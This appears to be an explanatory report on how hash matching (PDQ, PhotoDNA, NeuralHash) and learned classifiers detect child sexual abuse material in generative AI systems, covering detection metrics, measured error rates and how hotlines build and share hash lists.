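# Hash matching and learned classifiers in generative AI safety

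## What is scanned, and how detection is measured

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is any image, video or other depiction of the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. Online platforms look for it using hash matching and classifiers. Hash matching turns each file into a short fingerprint, called a hash, and checks it against a hash list, a database of hashes of material that people have already verified. A classifier is a trained model that scores how likely an image or text is to belong to a category, without comparing it with any list. Platforms adopted both tools for photographs and videos that users upload and share.

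Image generators added a new source of such material. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) dates the change to 2021 and 2022, when developers released the first open-source diffusion models. These models turn random noise step by step into a detailed picture that fits a written description. AI-generated CSAM is CSAM made or altered with a generative model, whether or not it depicts an identifiable child. Developers who want to keep it out of their systems have adopted the platforms' tools, but how well those tools work for this purpose depends a good deal on whether anyone has seen the material before.

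### Known and novel material

Known material is material that a hotline or another trusted body has verified and put on a hash list. Novel material is any material not on a list, regardless of its age or origin. For example, a ten-year-old photograph that no hotline has come across is novel, and an AI-generated image that a hotline verified and hashed yesterday is known.

A cryptographic hash changes completely when any bit of the file changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when someone resizes, compresses or slightly edits the image. Both work only if the original's hash is already on the list. Platforms need classifiers to detect everything else. *Minimum Child Safety Measures for Online Platforms*, from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), recommends them for newly produced or little-circulated material. NCMEC also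 runs the CyberTipline, through which companies and the public report suspected abuse.

Most of what companies find on ordinary platforms is known material. According to NCMEC, Google has estimated that about 90% of the imagery it reports to the CyberTipline is already known. This estimate covers only what Google detects and reports, and hash matching is very good at detecting known images. The figure excludes novel material that no tool caught, so known images could make up a much smaller share of what is in circulation. Platforms do not usually publish how many images each technology found, so the difference is hard to estimate from outside.

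Hash matching is less useful against newly generated images, because each run of a generator produces a new picture that practically no hash list can contain yet. Lists regain some of their use later if the image circulates and a hotline obtains it. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK hotline that finds, verifies and hashes CSAM, treats AI-generated images that look like photographs in the same way as photographs and adds them to its hash list, as IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* explains. Cartoon-style and other non-photographic images go on a separate list. A platform can then block later uploads of a generated image, but the list does not help the developer whose model produces the image for the first time. Existing hashes also do not protect a child whose abuse images are already on the lists from new generated images, since a new image in that child's likeness has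 a new hash.

IWF analysts assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as CSAM in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 in all of 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). The hotline's own announcement also puts the six-month count above the total for 2025 (IWF, 2026). The IWF's annual data give a slightly higher 2025 total of 4,586, which makes the increase 38%. Those 4,586 images were about 1% of the 449,298 images that the IWF recorded as showing child sexual abuse that year.

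AI-generated abuse videos increased faster, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, according to IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), which counts 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in total for 2025. Desmarais (2026), in *Infinite violations*, reports that AI-generated imagery grew by 14% that year. If that percentage covers both stills and videos, still images fell from roughly 7,000 in 2024 to 4,586 in 2025, and the jump in 2026 starts from a low base.

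All these numbers depend on what analysts can see and recognise. The IWF reports that analysts used to rely partly on a glossy, over-polished look, but that by 2025 many generated images were grainy and badly lit, like ordinary photographs. Sometimes its experts can tell an image is synthetic only because they know the victim and know the scene never happened. A convincing image of a child whom nobody at the hotline recognises may well be counted as a photograph. Images that people generate on their own computers and keep, or exchange over encrypted connections, are not counted at all. The counts are therefore better read as a minimum than as an estimate of the total, and a year-on-year rise can reflect where analysts searched as well as what offenders made. Ó Ciardha and colleagues recount, for instance, that in 2023 one month's search of one dark-web forum gave the IWF over 20,000 explicit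 pictures that it suspected were made with AI, though it classed only 27% of them as illegal under UK law.

AI-generated CSAM harms real children, most directly the children it depicts. Offenders make new images of past victims. They have trained freely downloadable models on images of the abuse of one survivor, now in her twenties, whom the IWF calls Olivia. Offenders also turn ordinary photographs into sexual images and use them to extort money or real sexual images from the child. Some of the people who make such images are classmates. Report Remove, a UK service that helps under-18s to have sexual images of themselves removed, received 420 reports from children in the first half of 2026 about images they believed to be faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Some of those fakes may have been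 made with ordinary editing software rather than AI. Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe further harms: police lose time working out whether the child in a picture exists and needs rescue, a market in custom images rewards production, and some viewers may move on to other offences. The evidence on viewers is the weakest, because it comes largely from surveys and studies of people who already used CSAM. Even without that evidence, the argument that synthetic images are a harmless substitute fails, because the use of victims' likenesses, extortion and lost police time are harmful regardless of the effect on viewers.

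### Four places to scan

Four groups take part in detection. Developers build the models. Model hosts let people download models or run them on the host's own computers. Hotlines receive reports, verify material and supply hashes, and police investigate offenders and identify victims. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that access to CSAM and technical expertise are badly matched among these groups, because developers have the engineers but are generally not allowed to hold CSAM, while police are allowed to hold it but can lack the money or technical skill to build detectors. Each group can reach different parts of a generative system, which has four places where a scan makes sense.

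Scanning can begin with the training data. A developer collects images from the internet, often billions of them, and can match them against hash lists, run a classifier over them and exclude websites with a record of hosting abuse. Because scraped images have already circulated, some of the CSAM among them is known, and hash matching can detect it much as it does on a platform. A model trained on a clean dataset may still be able to produce CSAM by combining harmless pictures of children with adult sexual material that it learned separately.

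Once the model is in use, the developer or host can scan what users type and upload. A hash list will catch uploaded images that are known CSAM. Image hashes don't apply to typed requests, or prompts, so a text classifier has to judge what the user is asking for. Misuse of photo editing is even harder to detect, because a holiday picture of a child matches no hash list and ought to score low on any CSAM classifier. The instruction that comes with the picture may be the only sign that the user wants a sexual image, so the detector has to consider picture and text together.

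The third place to scan is the model's outputs, where hash lists help least, for the reason already given. A developer can run an image classifier on each picture before the user sees it. This has an advantage over prompt scanning because it evaluates the picture itself, while a prompt scanner's prediction is based on the wording of the request.

The last place to scan is the model file itself. Much of the trade in abusive models is in LoRAs, small add-on files that specialise an existing model, usually an image generator. The IWF reports that in December 2025 analysts found 202 models available on one dark-web forum, including some that reproduce the likenesses of identified abuse victims. Like images, these files can be known or novel. Some hosts compare uploaded models with a list of cryptographic hashes of models that others have identified as made for abuse. Kale and colleagues note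 that this finds exact copies but misses files that differ even slightly, and that most hosts act only after somebody has flagged a model. A newly trained LoRA is entirely novel, so a host would have to analyse the file's contents to recognise it.

Which of the four places can be scanned depends on how the model is released. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can scan training data, inputs and outputs, and does not distribute the model file. When a developer publishes the model for download, users run it on their own machines, where nobody checks prompts or pictures. The developer can attach a safety filter, but whoever downloads the model controls it. Scanning is then limited to the training data before release and the copies and add-ons that pass through hosting sites afterwards. Kale and colleagues report that most AI-generated abuse material currently comes from open-source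 models, and the IWF's analysts similarly say that offenders prefer them. On these accounts, prompt and output classifiers, the best-developed safeguards of commercial services, do not cover most of this material.

### How to measure a detector

A detector can make a mistake by flagging something harmless or by missing something it should have found. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Recall is the share of the items it is meant to find that it flags, so a detector with 90% recall misses one in ten of them.

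Recall and the false positive rate usually rise and fall together. A classifier gives each item a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which items are flagged. A lower cut-off catches more of the material sought but also flags more harmless items. Perceptual hashing requires the same kind of choice, because someone has to set the match threshold, the largest distance between two hashes that still counts as a match. A recall figure is therefore of little use without the false positive rate at the same setting, since a detector that flags everything has perfect recall.

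People who work with the results tend to care most about a third number. Precision is the share of flagged items that the detector flagged correctly. It depends on the detector and also on prevalence, the share of all scanned items that really are of the kind sought. To see how, take all the items that pass through. A fraction equal to recall × prevalence is of the kind sought and gets a flag. A fraction equal to the false positive rate × (1 − prevalence) is harmless and gets a flag anyway. Precision is the first fraction divided by the sum of both:

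precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

In a hypothetical example, a service scans one million images, of which 100 are CSAM, a prevalence of 0.01%. Its classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, so it flags 90 of the 100 abuse images and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the roughly 1,090 flags are correct, a precision of about 8%. Overall accuracy is close to useless here because the classifier scores about 99.9%, while a program that never flagged anything would score 99.99%.

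The same invented classifier looks very different when the material is less rare.

| Prevalence | Abuse images per million | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 90,000 | 900 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 1% |

For rare material, precision reaches 50% only when the false positive rate falls to about recall × prevalence. At a prevalence of one image in 10,000, that is roughly 0.009%, about one eleventh of the rate in the example. Finding all 100 abuse images instead of 90 would raise precision only from 8% to 9%, whereas cutting the false positive rate to a tenth would raise it to 47%. Running the detector where the material is more common also raises precision, for example on accounts that other users have already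 reported instead of on every upload.

This is also why a precision figure from a laboratory test rarely holds on a live service. Testers often use a collection in which half the items are the kind they are looking for. The same hypothetical classifier would reach 99.9% precision on such a collection. Recall and the false positive rate carry over better, but they also change if the live images differ from the test images. For example, generated pictures may differ from the photographs on which a developer trained a classifier.

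If the list contains no mistakes, exact hash matching has a false positive rate of practically zero, because two different files almost never share a modern cryptographic hash by accident. Its flags therefore stay reliable at any prevalence. However, it finds only exact copies of listed files, so its recall on novel material is zero. Perceptual hashes can also match edited copies but are slightly less reliable, and classifiers can detect unlisted material but are less reliable still.

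Recall is harder to measure than false positive rate or precision. Anyone with a large collection of harmless pictures can estimate a false positive rate, and a platform can estimate precision by having reviewers check what its detector flags. Measuring recall requires counting what the detector missed, so a tester needs a collection of verified CSAM, which few organisations can legally hold. Kale and colleagues add that no public benchmark exists even for organisations with access to such material. An outsider comparing two detectors' recall therefore usually has to rely on figures from the organisations that built them or from a hotline that agreed to run the test.

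## How perceptual hashes recognise a known image

A perceptual hash system scales each image to a standard size, removes the colour, measures certain features, and encodes them as a fixed-length code. It then calculates the distance between this code and each code on the hash list, and flags the image if any distance is at or below the match threshold.

Perceptual hashes differ mainly in which features they measure. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, distinguishes three families. Some hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, divide the picture into squares and describe each one. Others, such as Meta's PDQ, break the picture down into waves. A third group, which includes Apple's NeuralHash, leaves the choice of features to a neural network. PDQ is the easiest to explain because its code is public.

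### PDQ step by step

Meta, then still called Facebook, released PDQ as open source in August 2019. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) credits an older public algorithm, pHash, with much of the inspiration. Cole (2026), in *Similarity at scale*, illustrates the steps on a sample image:

1. The program shrinks the image to at most 512 × 512 pixels and keeps only the brightness of each pixel.
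2. It blurs the result and reduces it to 64 × 64 pixels.
3. It applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the small picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine stripes. PDQ keeps a 16 × 16 block of the broader patterns, which gives 256 numbers, one for the strength of each pattern.
4. It finds the median of the 256 numbers and writes a 1 for every number above the median and a 0 for every other number.

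The result is a hash of 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The distance between two hashes is the Hamming distance, the number of bits that differ. PDQ also gives each image a quality score, because a nearly uniform picture, such as a photograph of a blank wall, has too few features for a useful hash.

Resaving a picture as a JPEG or resizing it mostly changes fine detail, which PDQ discards before it calculates the hash. Even two correct PDQ programs can produce hashes that differ by a few bits for the same file. According to the documentation of one independent version on pkg.go.dev, a catalogue of software packages, this happens because software libraries resize images differently.

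A much smaller example shows how the calculation produces the bits. It uses strips of eight pixels, with brightness values from 0 to 10, and four wave patterns, each rounded to a row of plus and minus signs. A pattern's strength in a strip is the sum of the pixel values under its plus signs minus the sum of those under its minus signs. The strip on the hash list reads 9, 8, 3, 2, 1, 2, 6, 7. A copy that came out of compression slightly brighter reads 10, 9, 5, 2, 2, 3, 6, 8. An unrelated strip reads 9, 3, 2, 8, 4, 1, 1, 4.

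| Pattern | Listed strip | Copy | Unrelated strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + + − − − − | 6 → 1 | 7 → 1 | 12 → 1 |
| + + − − − − + + | 22 → 1 | 21 → 1 | 2 → 0 |
| + − − − + + + − | −2 → 0 | −3 → 0 | −2 → 0 |
| + − − + + − − + | 0 → 0 | −1 → 0 | 18 → 1 |
| Median | 3 | 3 | 7 |

The listed strip has the hash 1100. Six of the copy's eight pixels have changed, but its hash is still 1100, so the distance is 0. The unrelated strip has the hash 1001, which differs from 1100 in two of the four positions. A threshold of 0 or 1 therefore accepts the copy and rejects the unrelated strip. Adding the same brightness to every pixel would not change any of the numbers, because each pattern has as many plus signs as minus signs.

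Four bits are far too few for real use. The median rule always produces two ones and two zeros, so only six different hashes exist. If all six are equally common, one unrelated strip in six will match by accident. The median rule also explains why distances between real PDQ hashes are almost always even, because two codes with the same number of ones must differ in an even number of places.

On Cole's sample image, strong JPEG compression changes 2 of the 256 bits and shrinking the picture by 75% changes 10, while a different picture differs by 120 bits. Unrelated pictures should differ in about half their bits, or around 128. McKeown and Buchanan (2023), in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, checked this on about 50 million random pairs of photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. For PDQ, the average distance was 50% of the bits, with a standard deviation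 of 3.2%, or about 8 bits. PDQ's developers recommend a threshold of about 30 bits, about 12 standard deviations below the average.

If the 256 bits were independent coin tosses, two unrelated images would come within 30 bits of each other about once in 10<sup>38</sup> pairs. Real photographs fit this model less well. The closest of the 50 million pairs was only 10 bits apart, although it may have been two versions of one photograph, because McKeown and Buchanan had removed only exact duplicates from the collection. Still, the false positive rate depends on unusually close pairs, which the average and standard deviation don't describe.

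In *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019) report a rare test of PDQ's recall on real CSAM. They used 225,887 images that Australian police had seized in ten investigations and reviewed by hand. They converted each image to a randomly chosen file format and hashed it again. At a threshold of 30, 99.96% of the converted copies matched their originals, and almost 95% had exactly the same hash. Nearly all copies shrunk to 256 pixels on the longer side also matched, but matching became unreliable for very small previews. Edits that change more of the visible picture move the copy's hash further from the original's, until the two no longer match.

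Dalins and colleagues measured how evenly the hash bits were split between 0 and 1, but not how often two different pictures match. Some bits leaned towards one value, particularly among the abuse images. The researchers expected some of this, since pictures of one kind tend to share a layout, as passport photographs do. A bit that nearly always has the same value does little to tell two pictures apart, which also matters a good deal for PhotoDNA and NeuralHash.

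Perceptual matching also takes more computing time. In the Australian test, PDQ hashed most files within about 0.08 seconds, compared with 0.02 seconds for MD5, an old cryptographic hash. Looking up a hash takes longer too, because the program must find every listed hash within 30 bits of it, not just an identical one. Dalins and colleagues built an index that cut the search time by about a third. They thought the extra time worthwhile, because investigators need not look again at copies the software recognises.

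### PhotoDNA and NeuralHash

Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA in 2009, and it became the standard tool for recognising known images. In *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*, his written testimony to a US congressional committee, Farid (2019) credited it with more than 95% of the nearly 18 million reports that the CyberTipline received in 2018.

Microsoft has never published the full PhotoDNA algorithm. Outside researchers study it by running leaked code, which produces a hash for any image but doesn't reveal the steps. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, pieced together the likely steps from that code and the developers' general descriptions. PhotoDNA seems to turn the image grey, shrink it to 26 × 26 pixels and divide it into 36 overlapping squares, each 6 pixels wide. In each square it measures how sharply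 the brightness rises and falls, horizontally and vertically, which gives four numbers between 0 and 255. The 36 squares yield 144 numbers of 8 bits each, or 1,152 bits.

Two such hashes are usually compared by their Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers. If all 144 numbers differ by 12.5, for instance, the distance is 150. Microsoft has not disclosed which distance measure or threshold it uses. Steinebach judged a threshold between 150 and 175 to be a good compromise, and later researchers have tested PhotoDNA at those values.

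The length of a hash is a poor guide to how many pictures it can tell apart. PhotoDNA's hash has 1,152 bits and PDQ's has 256, but PhotoDNA does not use its range of values evenly. Steinebach found that across 160,000 photographs, the 144 numbers in a PhotoDNA hash averaged 64, whereas an even spread from 0 to 255 would average 127.5. Numbers from the middle of the picture also tended to be higher than numbers from the edges.

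Apple presented NeuralHash in 2021 as part of a plan to check photographs on users' devices before they reached its iCloud storage service. A neural network turns the picture into a set of features, which a further calculation turns into a 96-bit hash. The network learned which features count from training images, so a network with different training would produce different hashes. This makes NeuralHash a learned detector with some of the unpredictability of a classifier, although it still needs a list of known images to compare with. Apple withdrew the plan after strong criticism over privacy and security, but the software remains on its devices.

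### Testing PhotoDNA and NeuralHash on faces

The most thorough independent measurement of both functions appears in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, which Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel published at USENIX Security in 2026. They hashed 202,599 celebrity portraits from CelebA, a public research dataset, compared every photograph with every other, and sorted the matches by whether the two pictures looked the same. Nobody had altered the photographs to produce a match, so any false match arose by chance.

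PhotoDNA matched one pair of different pictures at a threshold of 150 and 32 such pairs at 175. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel had also found at least 4,629 duplicates or near-duplicates in the collection. A perceptual hash ought to match these, but PhotoDNA missed 24.1% of them at a threshold of 150 and 17.8% at 175.

A comparison with an ideal hash, whose bits are all independent and evenly split, shows what one false match among 200,000 photographs means for a large hash list. Two unrelated pictures share an ideal hash of n bits with a probability of 1 in 2<sup>n</sup>. After removing duplicates, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel had 197,970 photographs, which form about 19.6 billion pairs. An ideal hash of about 34 bits would produce one false match in that many pairs, since 2<sup>34.2</sup> is roughly 19.6 billion. Thirty-two false matches correspond to about 29 bits. On these portraits, PhotoDNA's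 1,152 bits therefore separate different pictures about as well as 34 or 29 ideal bits, a number called the effective length.

A service that scans an upload compares it with every hash on the list, and each comparison is another chance of an accidental match. As long as the result is small, the chance that a harmless image matches something is roughly

false positive rate ≈ list size / 2<sup>effective bits</sup>

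For a list of ten million hashes, this gives a false positive rate of about 0.05% (10 million / 19.6 billion) at a threshold of 150, and about 1.6% at 175. The rate grows in proportion to the list, so a service that doubles its list also doubles its false matches, even if the software and threshold stay the same.

| PhotoDNA on face photographs | Threshold 150 | Threshold 175 |
|---|---|---|
| False matches among all pairs | 1 | 32 |
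| Near-duplicates missed | 24.1% | 17.8% |
| Effective length in bits | 34.2 | 29.2 |
| False positive rate, list of 1 million | 0.005% | 0.16% |
| False positive rate, list of 10 million | 0.05% | 1.6% |

Suppose a service compares one million portraits with ten million hashes, and 100 of the portraits are copies of listed abuse images. At a threshold of 150, it would find about 76 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 500 harmless pictures. At 175, it would find about 82 and wrongly flag about 16,000. Raising the threshold would therefore reduce precision from about 13% to 0.5%.

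NeuralHash did worse in some respects. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel counted only exact matches between its 96-bit codes and still found 12 false ones among the same portraits. Its effective length was about 31 bits. The first false match appeared after about 70,000 photographs, whereas a perfect 96-bit hash would need around 280 trillion. NeuralHash also missed 64.7% of the near-duplicates. Apple's design also allows near matches, which would lower that figure but increase the number of false matches. Apple reproduced all of these results.

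Apple's engineers said that their planned system would flag an account only after about 30 matches, which a person would then check. A single false match would therefore not have exposed a user. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year. Such a threshold works well if false matches are independent, but less well if one person's photographs resemble each other and tend to produce false matches together, as many portraits of the same face might.

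Faces can cause false matches because portraits have similar layouts. When Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran the same test on photographs without people, neither function produced a false match. Each bit of NeuralHash was 1 about half the time for those photographs, but for faces, 30 of the 96 bits clearly had one value more often than the other, and about 14% of the pairs of bits were positively or negatively correlated. Heavy blurring made the portraits even more alike, and false matches rose from 12 to 270. The abuse images in the Australian test of PDQ showed a milder form of the same bias.

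These numbers are very uncertain, partly for reasons that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel point out themselves. CelebA consists mostly of frontal portraits of celebrities, more than 70% of them white. The organisations with access to CSAM that the two researchers approached had not agreed to a test by the time they submitted the paper, so nobody knows how PhotoDNA's effective length on real material compares. The false positive rates in the table also assume that both the uploads and the list look like CelebA. Real uploads include landscapes, meals and screenshots, which should match by accident far less often, so the table is probably too pessimistic for a general service, perhaps by a lot.

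The estimate for a threshold of 150 is based on a single false match. By the usual statistics for rare events, the true rate could be anywhere from about forty times lower to five or six times higher. The estimate for 175 is much firmer because it is based on 32 false matches. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel say that their results hold for the version of PhotoDNA now in use, but Microsoft has not said which threshold services use, so it is unclear which column of the table is closer to practice, or whether either is close.

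The figures for missed copies also need caution, because the near-duplicates in CelebA include the same portrait with another colour filter and even separate photographs of one person in a very similar pose. A hash list is mainly meant to find copies of one picture, and a second photograph from the same session is strictly a new picture. Steinebach tested ordinary copies by compressing and resizing 2,000 photographs. PhotoDNA recognised almost 99% of them at a threshold of 150 and more than 99% at 175. Recall on re-saved or resized files is therefore probably much closer to 99% than to 76%.

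### The claim of one error in 50 billion

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel compare their results with an error rate long associated with PhotoDNA, 1 in 50 billion. The figure began as one of the requirements for a detection technology that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid set out in 2008. The technology had to take less than two milliseconds per image, wrongly flag no more than one image in 50 billion, recognise at least 99% of the images sought, and reveal nothing identifiable about a picture. In an interview for SafeToNet Foundation's *Safeguarding Podcast* (2021), Farid agreed that these terms were "set up to fail" and that meeting any one of them would have been impossible. He was referring to the problem as the industry first posed it, before he and Microsoft narrowed it to finding known images.

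In his 2019 testimony, Farid gave PhotoDNA's "expected error rate" as 1 in 50 billion, without saying how anyone had arrived at it. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023), as quoted by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, gives a false positive rate of no more than 1 in 50 billion "based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced this figure to Farid's testimony and found no published test behind it. Steinebach mentions an even lower rate, which he attributes to NCMEC, of less than one false positive in a trillion. He suspects that this figure mixes measurement with mathematical assumptions.

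Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that the real error rate is many orders of magnitude higher than claimed. That is right if the claimed rate of 1 in 50 billion refers to images scanned, as the 2008 requirement does. But the testimony does not specify this, and the 50 billion could also refer to comparisons between two hashes. In that case, the claim is close to the new measurement at a threshold of 150, which is one false match in 19.6 billion pairs. The two rates are within a factor of three of each other, and the difference is not meaningful with only one false match. At a threshold of 175, the measured rate is about one in 600 million comparisons, or some eighty times the claimed rate.

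Even on the generous reading, the number doesn't support the way people have used it. A service with ten million listed hashes makes ten million comparisons for each upload. At one error in 50 billion comparisons, it would wrongly flag about one image in 5,000. With 100 million uploads a day, that would be 20,000 false matches a day, whereas a reader of the Commission's report would more likely expect one every year or two.

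Steinebach's earlier study found no false matches at thresholds of 150 and 175, mostly because it made fewer comparisons. He compared 600 photographs with a collection of 160,000, and another 2,000 photographs with each other, for a total of about 98 million comparisons. At the rate Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured for a threshold of 175, that many comparisons would produce about 0.16 false matches on average, so finding none was the most likely result. Steinebach warned that his tests were small compared with real use and that services might need a stricter threshold.

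Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel write that Meta reported a false positive rate of 0.12% after appeals for 2024, and they consider it in line with their own estimates. Their estimates are shares of all harmless images scanned, but they do not say what Meta's figure is a share of, so the two may not be comparable. A rate "after appeals" more naturally describes the share of flagged items, or of removals, that turned out to be wrong. If so, precision, as the previous section uses the term, would be 99.88%.

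The size of the platform supports this interpretation. According to Farid's testimony, Facebook alone receives about one billion uploads a day. If 0.12% of harmless uploads were falsely flagged, Facebook would have to handle over a million false flags every day. If instead 0.12% of flags were wrong, and one upload in 10,000 were a known abuse image, the false positive rate would be around one in ten million. This would be thousands of times lower than the estimate for face photographs and a list of ten million hashes. Stricter thresholds, the variety of real uploads and human checks before removal could all help explain such a gap. Appeals also miss users who never complain, so the true share of mistakes could be higher. Either way, the 0.12% does not confirm the laboratory estimates.

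For a developer adopting one of these hashes, the lack of public testing is a bigger problem than any single error rate. PDQ's code and recommended threshold are public, so anyone with a suitable image collection can measure its false matches against a list of a given size, but outsiders have to guess PhotoDNA's threshold. With either hash, a sensible first step is to run it on a large sample of one's own harmless images, including many faces, before deciding what should happen automatically after a match.

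### Why a new image does not match

Better thresholds and longer codes would reduce these errors, but unlisted images would still go undetected, which was a serious gap even before image generators. *Rethinking the detection of child sexual abuse imagery on the internet*, a presentation with data up to 2018, reports that 84% of the images in its data were reported only once. Adding the hash of such an image to a list catches nothing, because no second copy turns up to match it. Most images can be reported only once even if most of what platforms report is known material, because a small number of images can circulate in very many copies.

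Hash matching usually misses a newly generated picture because the hash depends only on the arrangement of light and dark, which is new in each such picture. Its PDQ code will typically differ from every code on the list by around 128 bits, as an unrelated photograph's would. The subject of the picture makes no difference. In Ofcom's example, two very different pictures of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar pictures of different hamburgers may. A generated picture is likely to match only if it keeps nearly the whole composition of a listed image, as after a light edit.

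Raising the threshold cannot close this gap. PDQ would need a threshold near 128 bits to reach a typical new image, and each listed hash would then match about half of all unrelated pictures. PhotoDNA has the same problem much earlier, as false matches between faces increase steeply beyond a distance of about 225.

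## How hash lists are made and shared

Hotlines find and verify many of the images used in hash lists, and people make the verification decisions. INHOPE, the international network of hotlines, had 57 members in 52 countries in 2025 and exchanged over 4.7 million records of suspected CSAM that year, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

### From the first report to the first match

NCMEC adds hashes to its own list only from files that companies report to its CyberTipline. For example, a social network might report a newly uploaded photograph of abuse after a user reports it and a moderator confirms the report. According to NCMEC's *CY 2023 Report to the Committees on Appropriations* (2024), a trained analyst looks at the photograph and proposes it for the list. A senior analyst or manager must agree, and a member of upper management then gives final approval and adds the hash.

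A listed image needs several hashes, because companies use different software and nobody can turn one kind of hash into another without the image. NCMEC's sharing platform offers PhotoDNA and two cryptographic hashes, MD5 and SHA-1, according to *NCMEC Hash Sharing Platform*, by the children's charity Childhood. Video hashes vary even more between companies. The Tech Coalition, an association of 60 companies that work together on child safety, has a project with NCMEC that rehashes known abuse videos in formats Google and Meta can use. The project had processed more than 784,000 videos by the end of 2025, according to the coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025*.

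Companies that use the list then download the new hash. When someone uploads a copy of the photograph to another network, the software there finds the match. At many companies, a moderator checks the match before the company removes the copy and reports it to NCMEC. NCMEC's software also recognises the copy, so its analysts don't have to look at the photograph again.

The IWF's 17 analysts search the web for material themselves, as well as handling reports from the public. Its 14 assessors grade each image by severity and record the apparent age and sex of the children, and the IWF's software then creates the hash. Five quality reviewers check the assessments for accuracy and consistency. IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* explains that these reviewers answer to a different director from the rest of the hotline. The IWF also exchanges information with the UK government's Child Abuse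 Image Database, which holds material that police have seized. Police may know a victim's real age, for example that a person who looks about 18 in a picture was 16.

### How often reviewers disagree

Many organisations treat three agreeing reviewers as the standard, but practice varies. *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?* (Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou, 2026) describes five hash databases without identifying which organisation runs each. Two require three reviews. One went from three reviews to two after its own evaluation found that the third added little, and another uses more reviewers for harder cases. The fifth has no fixed procedure, and its members add hashes directly and can dispute each other's entries.

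Rottier and her colleagues also tested reviewers from the Dutch police on 2,031 images and videos. Two reviewers agreed on 89.4% of files when they could not see earlier votes, and on 97.1% when they could. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because most files fell into the same category. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

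Reviewers' agreement score was 0.67 when they could not see their colleagues' votes and 0.89 when they could, where 1 means perfect agreement. The 0.67 score implies that about 68% agreement would have occurred by chance. The higher score does not necessarily mean that reviewers made better decisions, since they may have followed their colleagues. The two conditions also used different files, which could explain part of the gap.

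Reviewers disagreed most often about age, about whether a pose was sexual, and about pictures that looked harmless but belonged to a known abuse series. Under Dutch case law, such a picture can count as CSAM if at least one other item in the series shows explicit abuse. A reviewer who does not recognise the series will probably classify the picture differently.

The rule for settling disagreements matters as much as the number of reviewers. In one of the databases, a disputed file stays off the list but can go to further reviewers until it has three identical votes. If 30% of reviewers would call a lawful but borderline picture CSAM, it has a 2.7% chance of being listed when the first three reviewers must all agree. The chance rises to about 16% when voting continues until either side has three votes, although "three reviewers agreed" would describe the listed picture in both cases. These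 figures assume that reviewers vote independently, which is not fully true in practice.

### The main schemes

A company needs both matching software and a list to match against. Microsoft owns PhotoDNA, which the Tech Coalition can sublicense to its members and, through a free programme called Pathways, to eligible outside companies. Of the 57 members that answered the coalition's 2025 survey, 37 used PhotoDNA and 13 used PDQ. NCMEC and the IWF have long supplied the lists that members use most, according to the Tech Coalition's *An Update on Voluntary Detection of CSAM*.

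NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies at the end of 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. More than 2,000 companies have registered to send reports to NCMEC, and just over 300 sent any that year. The difference suggests that many services still don't use NCMEC's hashes, though some may have no images to scan or may use another list. NCMEC also runs a list through which companies share hashes directly with each other, and another for sexually exploitative images that may not meet the US legal definition of CSAM.

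The IWF's list had 3,224,085 hashes at the end of 2025, and 54 members subscribed to it, according to the IWF's *All-time hash data*. The IWF added 317,101 newly identified images and videos that year. More than 200 organisations belong to the IWF, but some use only its other services, such as a list of web addresses where analysts have confirmed abuse material. Eligible small companies can use Image Intercept, an IWF matching service that requires little technical expertise.

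Through Lantern, a Tech Coalition programme, companies share information about people and activity as well as files. A company that finds abuse on its service can share a signal, such as an account, a web address or a pattern of behaviour, and other members then look for related activity on their own services. In one case, Meta shared signals about a man distributing abuse material. The payments company Block used them to find 18 accounts linked to suspected sales or purchases of CSAM, and Microsoft acted against several Xbox accounts.

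The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) shares hashes of terrorist content. Its member companies supply the hashes, and no hotline verifies them first. Terrorist content is harder to define than CSAM because context matters more. A propaganda video, for example, may also appear in a news report or a human rights archive.

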